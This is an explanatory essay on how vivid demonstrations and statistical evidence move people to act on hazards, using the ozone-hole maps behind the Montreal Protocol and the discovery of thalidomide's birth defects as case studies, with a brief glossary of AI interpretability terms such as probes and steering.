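# Vivid Demonstrations and Statistical Evidence in Moving People to Act on Hazards

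## Why some hazards show themselves and others have to be counted

Some hazards leave a sign that anyone can recognise, such as an infant with malformed limbs or a satellite map showing a hole in the ozone layer. Other hazards cannot be confirmed from any single victim, and people discover them only by counting thousands of cases and comparing one group with another. Epidemiologists, psychologists and political scientists have all asked which kind of evidence gets governments, firms and the public to act. AI safety researchers have recently taken up the question too, because some of what might be dangerous in an AI model lies in its internal computations, which laypeople cannot read.

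A vivid demonstration is a concrete picture, object, case or event that a layperson immediately recognises as a sign of a hazard. Statistical evidence is evidence of a hazard that appears only when someone counts and compares many cases. Evidence is legible if a layperson can understand it, whether or not it is sound. In the study of persuasion, narrative evidence is a story or single case used to support a claim. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, striking event that puts a problem on the political agenda.

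Writers on AI safety sometimes use "legible" in a more loaded sense. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls a problem legible when company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable, and takes this to imply that they are unlikely to release a system while the problem remains unsolved. Several commenters objected to tying understanding to response in this way. Whether people act on what they understand is an empirical question, so the narrower meaning is more useful.

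### Easy to grasp and well supported

How easily people grasp a piece of evidence is a separate question from how strongly it supports a causal claim, though the two are easy to confuse.

Epidemiologists often judge the strength of a causal claim by nine criteria that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed, none of which concerns whether a layperson would understand the evidence. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* defines them briefly. The cause must come before the effect. The claim is more convincing if the association is strong, if different observers with different instruments find it, if more exposure brings more harm, if one factor best predicts the outcome, and if experiments support it. It is also more convincing if it has a rational basis, if it fits what else is known, and if something similar holds in a neighbouring field.

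The strength of an association is usually expressed as a relative risk, which is how many times more common a harm is among the exposed than among the unexposed. A large relative risk is harder to explain away by a confounder, a hidden third factor that accompanies the exposure and itself produces the harm, because the confounder would need implausibly large associations with both. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, applied this reasoning to medical treatments and suggested that rate ratios above 10 very probably reflect a real effect. Studies without randomisation led medicine badly astray on hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but the relative risks in those cases were only about 2 (or a half, depending on the direction of the comparison).

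Glasziou and colleagues describe a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 ten-second periods with no movement. Counting half a success for those periods, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a rate ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720), or 1,440. Glasziou and colleagues warned that people tend to report successes and forget failures, so they looked for a series of cases and found one in which the trick worked for 15 of 19 children. A single case can be strong evidence when almost nothing would change without the treatment, but it proves very little for a condition that comes and goes on its own, such as migraine.

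There is no agreed line between weak and strong associations. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, the GRADE Working Group, which issues rules for rating medical evidence, treats a risk ratio between 2 and 5 as a strong association. The article also repeats the older warning that confounding can produce large associations and that a weak association may still be causal.

Legibility and strength can combine in four ways, and each has real examples.

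The evidence that the Zika virus causes birth defects was both plain and strong. Microcephaly, an abnormally small head, affects about 6 in every 10,000 live births in the United States. *Zika Virus and Birth Defects* (Rasmussen, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes a pregnant woman who spent seven days in Mexico, Guatemala and Belize in her eleventh week. She tested positive for Zika antibodies four weeks later, and scans at 19 to 20 weeks showed severe brain anomalies in the fetus. Zika infection is a rare exposure for a traveller, and a rare defect is unlikely to follow a rare exposure by coincidence. Under the paper's criteria, this is one way to prove the cause, provided that the exposure came at a critical time and doctors have carefully described the defect. The other way requires at least two good epidemiological studies, and that evidence fell short. One study found a risk ratio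 of about 50, but it had only eight cases and wide margins of error. Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that Zika does cause the defects, based partly on laboratory work that had found the virus in the brains of affected fetuses and infants.

Cancer clusters are as easy to see but are usually much weaker evidence of a hazard. When several neighbours on one street fall ill, residents see a pattern. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 investigations by American health agencies since 1990, covering 567 cancers of concern. The agencies confirmed an excess for 72 of them (13%). They linked three of the 72 to a suspected exposure, with varying certainty, and found a clear cause in only one investigation. Clusters can arise by chance, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Clusters*, and people who draw a neighbourhood's boundary after noticing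 the cases will include many chance clusters. Clusters among workers who share an exposure, such as asbestos, have been much more informative.

Valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy, shows that evidence can be strong without being plain. Spina bifida, in which the spine fails to close, also occurs in children whose mothers never took the drug, so one affected baby does not point to it. A case–control study, which starts from affected and unaffected infants and works back to what their mothers took, found an odds ratio of 20 for use in the first three months of pregnancy, as Rasmussen and colleagues report. (For a rare outcome an odds ratio is close to a relative risk.)

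Research on diet and cancer often reports effects that are neither obvious nor well supported. *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?* (2013) examined 50 common ingredients from random recipes in a cookbook and found articles on cancer risk for 40 of them. Of 264 assessments in single studies, 103 concluded that the food raised the risk and 88 that it lowered it, although three quarters of the estimates had weak statistical support or none. The typical study that concluded a food raised the risk reported a relative risk of 2.20. When meta-analyses pooled the studies, the median relative risk was 0.96, or almost no effect.

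### The arithmetic of visibility

Whether a hazard shows itself depends heavily on the base rate, or how common something is in the whole population before anyone considers a test or an exposure. Two invented hazards, with made-up numbers, illustrate this.

| | A drug taken in pregnancy | A widely shared exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 births | 1,000,000 people |
| Base rate of the harm | 1 in 100,000 | 5% over a lifetime |
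| Cases without the hazard | 10 | 50,000 |
| Share exposed | 1% (10,000 mothers) | 30% (300,000 people) |
| Effect on the exposed | harms 20% of pregnancies | relative risk of 1.2 |
| Added cases | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Change in the total | about 200 times as many | 6% more |

Without the drug, an obstetrician who delivers 200 babies a year would expect to see this defect once in 500 years of practice. With the drug on sale, she sees it about every two and a half years, and the drug causes 2,000 of every 2,010 cases. She can notice the link without statistical analysis. The base rate is realistic for phocomelia, a defect in which a hand or foot grows close to the trunk because part of the limb is missing. *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland* (Pakkasjärvi, Syvänen and colleagues, 2022) reports seven cases in 949,098 births over sixteen years and cites a worldwide figure of 0.62 per 100,000. Because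 such defects were otherwise so rare, the characteristic limb defects that thalidomide caused led Lenz and McBride to the drug independently, according to an account in *Teratology*.

A family doctor would be unlikely to notice the effect of the shared exposure among her own patients. If she has 2,000 patients, she would expect 100 of them to develop the disease during their lives without the exposure and 106 with it, but chance alone moves such a number by about ten in either direction. She also can't tell which patients became ill because of the exposure, because 15,000 of the 18,000 cases among the 300,000 exposed people would have happened anyway. By the usual formula, a study would need to follow roughly 8,000 exposed and 8,000 unexposed people for life to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Even if a study did detect a relative risk of 1.2, bias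 could easily produce a result of that size.

A little algebra shows what drives the contrast. If *p* is the share of people exposed and *RR* the relative risk, the exposure raises the total number of cases by a fraction *p* × (*RR* − 1). For the shared exposure that is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. For the drug it is 0.01 × 20,000, or 200 times the old total. The number of people harmed is the same expression multiplied by the base rate and the size of the population. So visibility depends on the proportional rise, while the toll depends on the rise and on how common the disease was to begin with. The shared exposure harms 1,000 more people than the drug and leaves no sign. (A count of cases does not capture severity, of course, and a limb defect from birth may weigh more than a disease in old age.)

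Real hazards also follow this pattern. An old axiom of prevention holds that many people at a small risk may produce more cases than a few people at a high risk. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, which draws on global burden of disease data, found that this is true of the risk factors for heart disease, stroke, diarrhoea and lower respiratory infections. Air pollution is probably the starkest current example. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to it, about one in eight worldwide, including half of all deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than a quarter of deaths from dementia. A doctor who certifies a death from dementia cannot tell whether it was one of those due to air pollution.

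The same arithmetic affects which causes of birth defects medicine has discovered. According to *Hormone Pregnancy Tests Were Teratogenic*, alert clinicians, rather than epidemiological studies, identified most of the established causes in humans by noticing a characteristic pattern in the children of exposed mothers. This is what we would expect if clinicians can notice only large effects on rare defects. They would mostly have missed causes that slightly raise the rate of a common defect.

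Wide exposure can also make a hazard hard for statisticians to detect. If all 1,000,000 people were exposed, there would be 60,000 cases and nobody unexposed to compare them with, so researchers would have to look to another country or an earlier decade. People also forget what the earlier decade was like. Proctor recalls in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* that lung cancer was once so rare that doctors took special notice of a case.

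### Why each waits for the others

A doctor who learns that a drug deforms infants can stop prescribing it, and her own patients benefit at once. Hazards that many people create and share are harder to act on, even when everybody accepts the evidence, because the people who act bear the burden while everyone benefits, including those who did nothing.

Suppose ten firms pollute the same air. Cleaning up costs a firm 5 units and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. A firm that cleans up therefore loses 4 units on its own clean-up, whatever the others do. But if all ten clean up, each pays 5 and gets 10, so they would all be better off than if none did. Economists call this a collective action problem.

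If new evidence doubles the estimated benefit, so that each clean-up is worth 2 units to every firm, the gain from a general clean-up rises from 5 units per firm to 15, but a firm acting alone still loses 3. Evidence that the hazard is worse makes an agreement more valuable, but each firm still has a reason to wait unless the benefit it gets from its own clean-up exceeds its cost. Evidence can also make promises easier to trust by showing which firms are breaking an agreement, and it can bring in voters or customers who punish firms that do nothing, which directly changes what those firms gain by waiting. It cannot lower the cost of cleaning up, which takes cheaper technology, or bind anyone to a promise, which takes a law or treaty.

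Commenters under *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* raised much the same difficulty about AI developers. One expected competitive pressure to make companies release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance that it had catastrophic unsolved safety problems. Another thought that leaders understand the danger but ignore it because holding back costs too much, and that a cheap enough remedy would make them "magically understand". These are forum opinions without data, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

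### Looking inside an AI model

A behavioural test of an AI model is an experiment that observes what the model does in a situation researchers have set up, without looking inside it. A warning shot is a worrying test result, or an incident short of catastrophe, that might prompt action on larger risks. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations.

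Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes it through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a new list. A single word may have thousands of numbers per layer. These numbers are complete and exact, but they have no labels, so a person unfamiliar with them can't tell what they mean.

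A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers associate with a concept and name. Typically they search for recurring patterns, read the passages where a pattern is strongest, and choose a label that seems to fit. Although the pattern is a mathematical fact about the model, the label is a human judgement, so a pattern labelled "deception" might also be strong in detective stories.

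A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. Researchers collect texts for which they know the answer, such as honest and dishonest statements, record the activations for each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. They can then use the formula to score new texts. A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, though the model may not use it. Probes can also be confounded. If the dishonest statements in the training set happened to be longer, the probe may have learned to measure length.

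Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature during computation. Because researchers intervene and compare the output with and without the change, steering is closer than a probe to the experiments on Bradford Hill's list. If the output changes as expected from the feature's label, that is evidence that the feature influences it. But strong steering can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself, and what it writes then may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

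## The ozone hole maps and the Montreal Protocol

A layperson cannot see the ozone layer, just as they cannot read the numbers inside a language model. Scientists made the hole over Antarctica visible by mapping it, and the way they drew the maps affected what people thought the hole meant.

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. About 90% of it is thinly scattered more than six miles up. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them up and frees their chlorine. Two other scientists had already argued that chlorine there would go on destroying ozone for decades. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told this history to the US Senate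 in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005). The main producers and users of CFCs signed the treaty in September 1987 to restrict these gases.

Governments began to act before anyone had mapped the ozone hole or even measured a loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1977 on the basis of theory alone. In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which obliged them to cooperate on research and invited them to control activities likely to harm the ozone layer.

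Theory predicted that total ozone would fall by only about 1% per decade, averaged over the globe, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* by Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on NASA's ozone data. Natural variation was large and it was hard to keep instruments accurate enough, so scientists expected to need a decade or more of measurements to detect the loss.

### One station's graph

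The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1957. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported in *Nature*, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, that ozone above Halley in the southern spring had fallen considerably. A fairly normal reading is 300 Dobson units, enough ozone to form a layer three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. The value at Halley first fell below 200 in October 1983, according to Gavin Schmidt (2017) in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a post on a climate scientists' blog. Benedick puts the loss at about 40% compared with the 1960s.

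The British figure was a plain graph. Farman and colleagues plotted the concentration of CFCs upside down, so that the CFC line fell along with ozone and readers could see the match at once. The match was weaker evidence than it looked, because many things grew steadily over those decades and would have matched about as well if plotted upside down. The stronger argument was in the text. The circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, which counted against the main natural explanation, and the paper proposed a reason why extreme cold would make Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine.

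Joseph Farman, one of the British scientists who discovered the ozone hole, said it seemed that nobody who knew anything about ozone had read the paper, in an interview that a reader quotes under Schmidt's post. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* quotes his colleague Jonathan Shanklin, who at first thought the finding was "only of scientific interest". IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* instead repeats the popular version, in which the discovery "struck" the world "with fear".

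### How NASA drew the hole

NASA already had the data, because its Nimbus-7 satellite had carried an ozone-mapping instrument called TOMS since 1978. According to a story that appears in many textbooks, and that Benedick repeated to the Senate, NASA's computers automatically rejected the low readings and nobody knew about them until the British paper appeared.

Schmidt and the two NASA scientists write that the software did not delete the low readings. It estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles, none of which had less than 200 units in total, and it flagged readings below 180 as unreliable. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed the flags within hours and looked for a ground station to check them against. The South Pole station reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's value, because someone there had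 read the wrong channels on the instrument. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments. The team received good South Pole data in October 1984, submitted an abstract in December and showed its first map at a conference in Prague in August 1985.

NASA had a map of the ozone hole before the British published their graph, but its team had not trusted the readings used to make the map until measurements from a ground station matched them.

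*Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) describes how the team made its maps. TOMS supplied about 140,000 readings a day. The team drew contour lines through places with equal ozone, as weather maps do for air pressure. It then divided the scale into a few wide bands and gave each an arbitrary colour, a technique known as false colour.

The contour lines turned scattered readings into a shape that anyone could compare with a continent. The maps also added to the evidence, because the Halley readings came from a single point and the maps showed a loss across the whole of Antarctica. The size of the shape depends on the value chosen for its outline, so an outline at 250 units encloses a larger area than one at 200.

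The wide bands made the map easy to read and gave the hole a sharp edge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one band runs from 180 to 210 units and the next from 210 to 240. Two neighbouring places with 209 and 211 units would get different colours despite differing by only 1%, while places with 181 and 209 units, which differ by about 15%, would get the same colour. A gradual change in ozone therefore looks abrupt on the map. Grevsmühl and Briday argue that NASA chose its colours to show a clear hole rather than just a gradation.

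The colours on the maps have no meaning apart from the key. One early map used vivid yellow and red to draw the eye to the centre, while the animations used blue and violet for the lowest values. The *New York Times*, which printed the first published map on 7 November 1985, had only black and white, and its shades made the centre look empty, although there is always some ozone there. The newspaper also gave the amounts as a thickness in centimetres, with less than 0.19 at the centre. This was easy to follow but made the layer sound very thin. The normal thickness is about 0.3 centimetres, and readers needed both numbers to see that the centre had lost a little over a third.

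NASA also printed series of maps with the same layout and colours, so that only the ozone changed from one to the next. One pair showed 3 October four years apart, with a large loss over Antarctica and no discernible change at lower latitudes. The weakness of such maps is that each shows a single day. The hole rotates and changes shape, and in 1983 it grew enough between 1 and 3 October to reach the tip of South America. A map from early October also doesn't show that the ozone recovers towards the end of each spring.

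Animations dealt with part of this problem. In late 1985 Mark Schoeberl of NASA filmed the maps with an automatic camera, so viewers could watch the hole form, swirl and return year after year. Its yearly return made the ozone loss harder to dismiss as a one-off event. The animations showed half the globe, much like the Apollo photograph of the whole Earth, and television news programmes often used the two together. This encouraged viewers to see a regional loss as a planetary one, though nobody yet knew whether it would spread.

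The team had extrapolated its standard profiles downwards, and Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge that the first map's values were inaccurate. However, when they compared it with a modern map for the same day, they found similar patterns and fairly small errors. TOMS was less reliable for the slow global trend. Dirt on its optics had degraded it within a year of launch, and an expert panel had judged it unfit to detect the small changes that the models predicted. In 1986 Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist at NASA who led the international assessments of ozone science, set up an Ozone Trends Panel to resolve disagreements between the satellite and ground-station measurements. The panel concluded, months after the treaty, that TOMS had overstated the depletion. An error of a few percent could hide a decline of 1% per decade but would barely alter a loss of 40%, so the Antarctic hole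 was probably what the satellite measured most reliably.

### The word "hole"

The British paper used the word "losses", and several people have been credited with the term "hole". Schmidt says that Rowland coined it some months before the *New York Times* article that first used it in public. Grevsmühl and Briday think that either Rowland or Donald Heath, a NASA scientist, probably suggested it to the newspaper's reporter, Walter Sullivan. Farman believed that it came from a NASA press release and that nobody quite admitted responsibility for it.

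Before then, according to Grundmann (2018) in *Ozone and climate governance*, people had described the problem as long-term depletion, like a fabric wearing threadbare. A hole seems more urgent than worn fabric because it already lets things through. The word "hole" correctly implied that less ozone lets in more ultraviolet radiation, but it exaggerated how much ozone was missing. Like the wide colour bands, it made a partial loss look like a gap with an edge.

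### Did the pictures shape the treaty?

Formal negotiations opened in December 1986, a year after the maps became public, and ended on 16 September 1987.

Benedick wrote in his book on the negotiations that the negotiators deliberately set the Antarctic findings aside because no theory could yet explain them. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, found that the records of the talks and the scientific advice were all consistent with this. The negotiators had good reason, because in late 1985 two natural causes were still credible, ozone-poor air welling up from below and the solar cycle. If the talks had rested on the hole and it had turned out to be natural, opponents could have used that against the whole treaty. Benedick testified that he insisted his delegation never exaggerate the science, to avoid giving the other side a "gratuitous weapon".

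The timing also supports him. The Vienna Convention came two months before the British paper, and governments had agreed in 1985 to resume talks on a protocol and aim to finish within two years. Scientists were still flying research aircraft over Antarctica while diplomats settled the final text, and the scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing.

The press covered ozone less than popular accounts suggest. Grevsmühl and Briday argue that the pictures were influential, but they count only a handful in circulation before the treaty and note that ozone received less attention in those years than the Chernobyl disaster, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or urban smog. Throughout this period, *New Scientist* called for a strict treaty but printed no image of the hole. European newspapers appear to have covered ozone less than American ones.

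The opposing case rests on what happened outside the formal agenda. The political scientist Karen Litfin wrote that the hole created a "sense of crisis", and the sociologist Reiner Grundmann interviewed participants in the talks. Grevsmühl and Briday build on both and trace where the maps went. In October 1985 the American embassy in London invited Farman to meet Watson, who had brought the maps, and Farman recalled that things moved much faster from then on. The maps also appeared in Senate hearings and in the international assessment of 1986, although the assessment's text used "ozone hole" only in connection with a volcanic eruption and El Niño.

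One delegate told Grundmann that Watson showed pictures of the hole at the start of the Montreal talks. The delegate compared this to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record but the jury has already heard it and "it's in their brain". In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Watson accepts that the Protocol did not explicitly take the hole into account but calls the hole's appearance "a major driving force". He also told Grundmann that the hole's size, yearly return and colours had impressed the European Community delegates in particular.

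Much of this disagreement arises because the writers address different questions. Benedick and Parson describe what the negotiators discussed and wrote down, while Litfin, Grundmann, and Grevsmühl and Briday ask what the negotiators had in mind. Meeting minutes can't show that a picture had no effect on the people present, but the evidence that it did is thin. It consists largely of recollections, including those of Watson, who had promoted the maps. Benedick has a stake too, since he presents the treaty as a triumph of careful science. Bhartia and McPeters, who might be expected to claim the most for their own maps, say that the hole "arguably" did not directly influence the signing, though it greatly helped the public and policymakers to accept what followed.

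The pictures cannot explain why the talks began, or why the United States wanted controls, since it had joined the countries pressing for them in 1983. They may help explain why the European Community, the main opponent, gave way. If so, Watson's presentations probably did more than public pressure, because the European press had covered the subject very little. Another possible explanation is commercial. Leading producers could turn to substitutes and, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, expected regulation to hurt their new rivals more than themselves.

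Another vivid episode came late in the negotiations, when opponents within the American administration tried to reverse its position. The press learned that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, had suggested that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and newspapers mocked this as the "Ray-Ban plan". Benedick says the ridicule and backlash eventually led President Reagan to reaffirm his support for strong controls. The mockery gave people no new information about ozone, but the evidence that it influenced a government is about as good as the evidence that the maps did.

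### The complaint about penguins

Two weeks before the signing, British television showed *The Hole in the Sky*, an American documentary that featured NASA's maps. Debora MacKenzie reviewed it in *New Scientist* and regretted that it started from Antarctica. She argued that scientists understood and observed the effect of CFCs over most of the globe much better than this "amazing singularity", which might have nothing to do with CFCs. She thought existing knowledge already justified an ambitious treaty, and that the hole was diverting attention from the real danger.

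MacKenzie was right that the cause of the hole was still unsettled. Her claim that the global effect was better observed is weaker. Benedick points out that thirty years of measurements had not shown any statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. Scientists had a better theory of the global hazard but better measurements of the Antarctic loss. Some journalists argued that the lack of an explanation for the hole was all the more reason to act as a precaution.

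### From Montreal to London

In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chemical reactions on clouds in the very cold polar stratosphere caused the ozone loss. These reactions convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns in spring. The aircraft expedition of 1987 found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss up to that time, and Schmidt regards its results as definitive evidence for the chlorine theory.

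In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had also declined by small but significant amounts over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says the report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann says the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes. The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to, because the expedition had settled the cause of the sudden Antarctic loss, while the slow global decline was harder to explain.

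Once scientists knew what caused the hole, policymakers had a chlorine level to aim for. The natural level over Antarctica was 0.6 parts per billion. It had tripled with no visible effect on ozone, and the collapse began only when it passed about 2. By the late 1980s atmospheric chlorine stood at 3 and was rising. If countries merely stabilised it, the Antarctic loss would be permanent, so the level had to come back down to 2 or less. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so continued emissions would keep adding to the total. The models behind the Montreal text had also failed to predict the hole, which suggested that they were underestimating future losses elsewhere. At London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs altogether, along with halons and carbon tetrachloride. The evidence that the hole influenced this decision does not depend on recollections of a slide show, and it is much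 stronger than the evidence that the hole influenced the Montreal Protocol.

The image of a hole could still move people before the evidence was in. Early in 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs, and President Bush moved the deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in a magazine sceptical of such alarms, objected that the danger had passed in less than a month. By late February satellite data showed a significant drop in chlorine monoxide, the compound that destroys ozone. If the article is right, the warning was wrong about that winter. The case for the phase-out still stood, because it rested on the Antarctic loss and the measured decline in the north.

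### Why global warming had no hole

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar tried to explain why the public took up the ozone threat much more readily than global warming. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar 1992), he argued that scientists' warnings about the climate attracted little attention until the drought of summer 1988 caused a scare, and that people became less receptive as the drama faded. Benedick similarly told the Senate that environmental groups exaggerated their case after that hot summer, and that the public grew apathetic when the predicted consequences did not soon appear.

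Ungar's later article, *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), describes two advantages that the ozone threat had over climate change. The first is what he calls a bridging metaphor, an image from popular culture that lets people understand a scientific claim without learning the science. In his example, retold in Vice's *finding the right metaphor for apocalypse*, the ozone layer is like a spaceship's shield that is breaking down, a danger familiar to anyone who has watched science fiction. The second is a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk that affects everyday life. People could connect the hole with sunbathing and skin cancer. Climate change, in Ungar's view, had neither advantage and stayed in "a public limbo". Grundmann adds that the ozone hole was a surprise, while none of the many symbols of climate change, from chimneys to stranded polar bears, is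 unexpected.

The hole metaphor plausibly explains why people paid attention to ozone loss, but it explains less well why governments acted. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, whereas greenhouse gases come from energy, transport, farming and housing everywhere. Grundmann thinks this difference explains most of the contrast between ozone and climate policy. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of the economics. The ozone threat also led to the American spray-can ban of 1977, eight years before anyone spoke of a hole.

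The metaphor has also entered popular beliefs about climate change. Meira Cartea, in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight out of ten Spaniards believe the hole in the ozone layer is the key physical cause of climate change, a link that science has never confirmed. His article in the magazine Mètode also describes the reverse belief, that climate change causes the hole.

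## The malformed infants of thalidomide, and a false alarm of the same kind

NASA's maps made the ozone hole plain to anyone, but scientists needed two more years to establish its cause. Around 1960, doctors in West Germany also faced an obvious harm with an unknown cause. They were seeing more and more babies whose hands grew almost straight from the shoulder, and anyone could see that something was wrong. A German doctor blamed a sedative called thalidomide almost five years after the first affected birth.

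The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in late 1957 under the name Contergan and advertised it as completely harmless. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, companies eventually sold it in 46 countries, and some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. The claim of safety rested largely on mice that had survived enormous doses. Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* explains that the mice had absorbed very little of the drug, which barely dissolves in water, and that nobody gave it to pregnant animals before pregnant women took it. Botting writes in defence of animal testing, but the suppliers also later pleaded that companies did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals then.

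### How doctors found the cause

The first affected child, who had damaged ears, was born on 25 December 1956, before Contergan went on sale. The father worked for Grünenthal and had received sample tablets for his wife, but nobody made the connection. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist called Weidenbach described a child with phocomelia of the arms and legs. He found no similar case in the German literature or in the records that a Bavarian institution for disabled people had kept since 1913. In September 1960 Kosenow and Pfeiffer told a paediatric meeting about two more children, born on consecutive days in the same small town. A year later Wiedemann reported 13 cases in ten months at his clinic in Krefeld, about forty times the rate of the 1950s, when the clinic had four cases in the whole decade.

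Doctors could tell from these counts that something new was harming babies, but not what it was. They considered a genetic condition, pollution and nuclear tests, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. *A history of thalidomide in India* points out that at least 25 genetic syndromes can produce similar arm defects, and that in most cases nobody had recorded whether the mother had taken the drug.

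The paediatrician Weicker came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. Five of the 20 case histories he had collected mentioned Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. He dropped the idea because someone had told him that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no babies with these malformations. His reasoning was sound, since a large exposed population without the defect would have been strong evidence that the drug was not the cause. But the information was false, because the drug was not on sale in the United States.

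Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, was certain that the cases had a single cause. When he asked one family about new drugs, they gave him a list of ten that did not include Contergan. He first suspected thalidomide on 11 November 1961, as he recalled in a 1992 lecture that Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz* reprints in part. About a fifth of the mothers had mentioned the drug in his first questionnaires, and half reported it once he asked about it by name, according to Tantibanchachai. A direct question can uncover things people had forgotten or thought too trivial to list, but it can also prompt parents searching for an explanation to remember something that did not happen, so the increase was not proof by itself. Weicker then rechecked his own files and found 34 cases with positive evidence that the mother had taken the drug.

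William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had reached the same suspicion five months earlier with far fewer cases. He delivered babies with malformed limbs on 4 May, 24 May and 8 June 1961, at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. At the worldwide rate of phocomelia, a hospital of that size would see one case in about forty years. The only drug in the mothers' case notes was thalidomide, sold in Britain as Distaval, and on 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it.

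Three cases in five weeks could hardly be a coincidence, but they were weaker evidence that the drug was the cause, because women who give birth at the same hospital in the same season have many other things in common. In a letter published in *The Lancet* on 16 December, McBride reported that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, while about 1.5% of all babies usually have some abnormality. That is a relative risk of about 13, above the threshold of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues suggested. The true ratio was probably larger, since the 1.5% covers abnormalities of every kind.

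Lenz later had statistical evidence as well. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that about one in 600 newborns in Hamburg (0.17%) had the new type of defect, while other malformations had not become more common. The drug caused the damage between the 27th and 40th day after conception. Several independent statistical estimates left them with no reasonable doubt that thalidomide was the cause.

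### What the makers replied

In October 1959 a neurologist, Voss, asked Grünenthal whether thalidomide could damage nerves. The company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases of nerve damage.

When Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 16 November 1961, the company promised him a visit within a few days. He thought this too slow and sent a registered letter the same day. Grünenthal withdrew the drug after ten more days of argument among the company, health authorities and experts, and Lenz believed that press reports were the main reason. Distillers, the British distributor, also withdrew it. McBride had warned Distillers' Australian representatives, but the British office received the news only on 21 November.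 Lenz found only conflicting and undocumented accounts of what happened to the warning in between.

Grünenthal went on denying for years that thalidomide caused malformations. Lenz came to suspect that the aim was to weaken the case against the company. At a later trial in Germany, nine defendants still maintained that there was no proof, as The Sydney Morning Herald reported. (The company now publishes a statement of deep regret.)

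Some people who doubted the link had no money at stake. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, probably the leading expert on the causes of birth defects, pointed out that some mothers had taken the drug and borne healthy children, while others had affected children and said they had never taken it. But a woman who took the drug after the sensitive weeks could have a healthy child, and a woman could take thalidomide unknowingly because some mixtures contained it without naming it. That same month George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, reported that thalidomide shortened the forelegs of rabbits.

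Warkany later wrote that the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal. He could not have had that proof when he expressed his doubts in April, because affected babies were still being born. A fetus that the drug harmed in late November 1961 would have reached full term in July 1962.

Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. It stayed on sale in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy, Japan and other countries for months after it was withdrawn in West Germany and Britain.

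### Twenty thousand American patients

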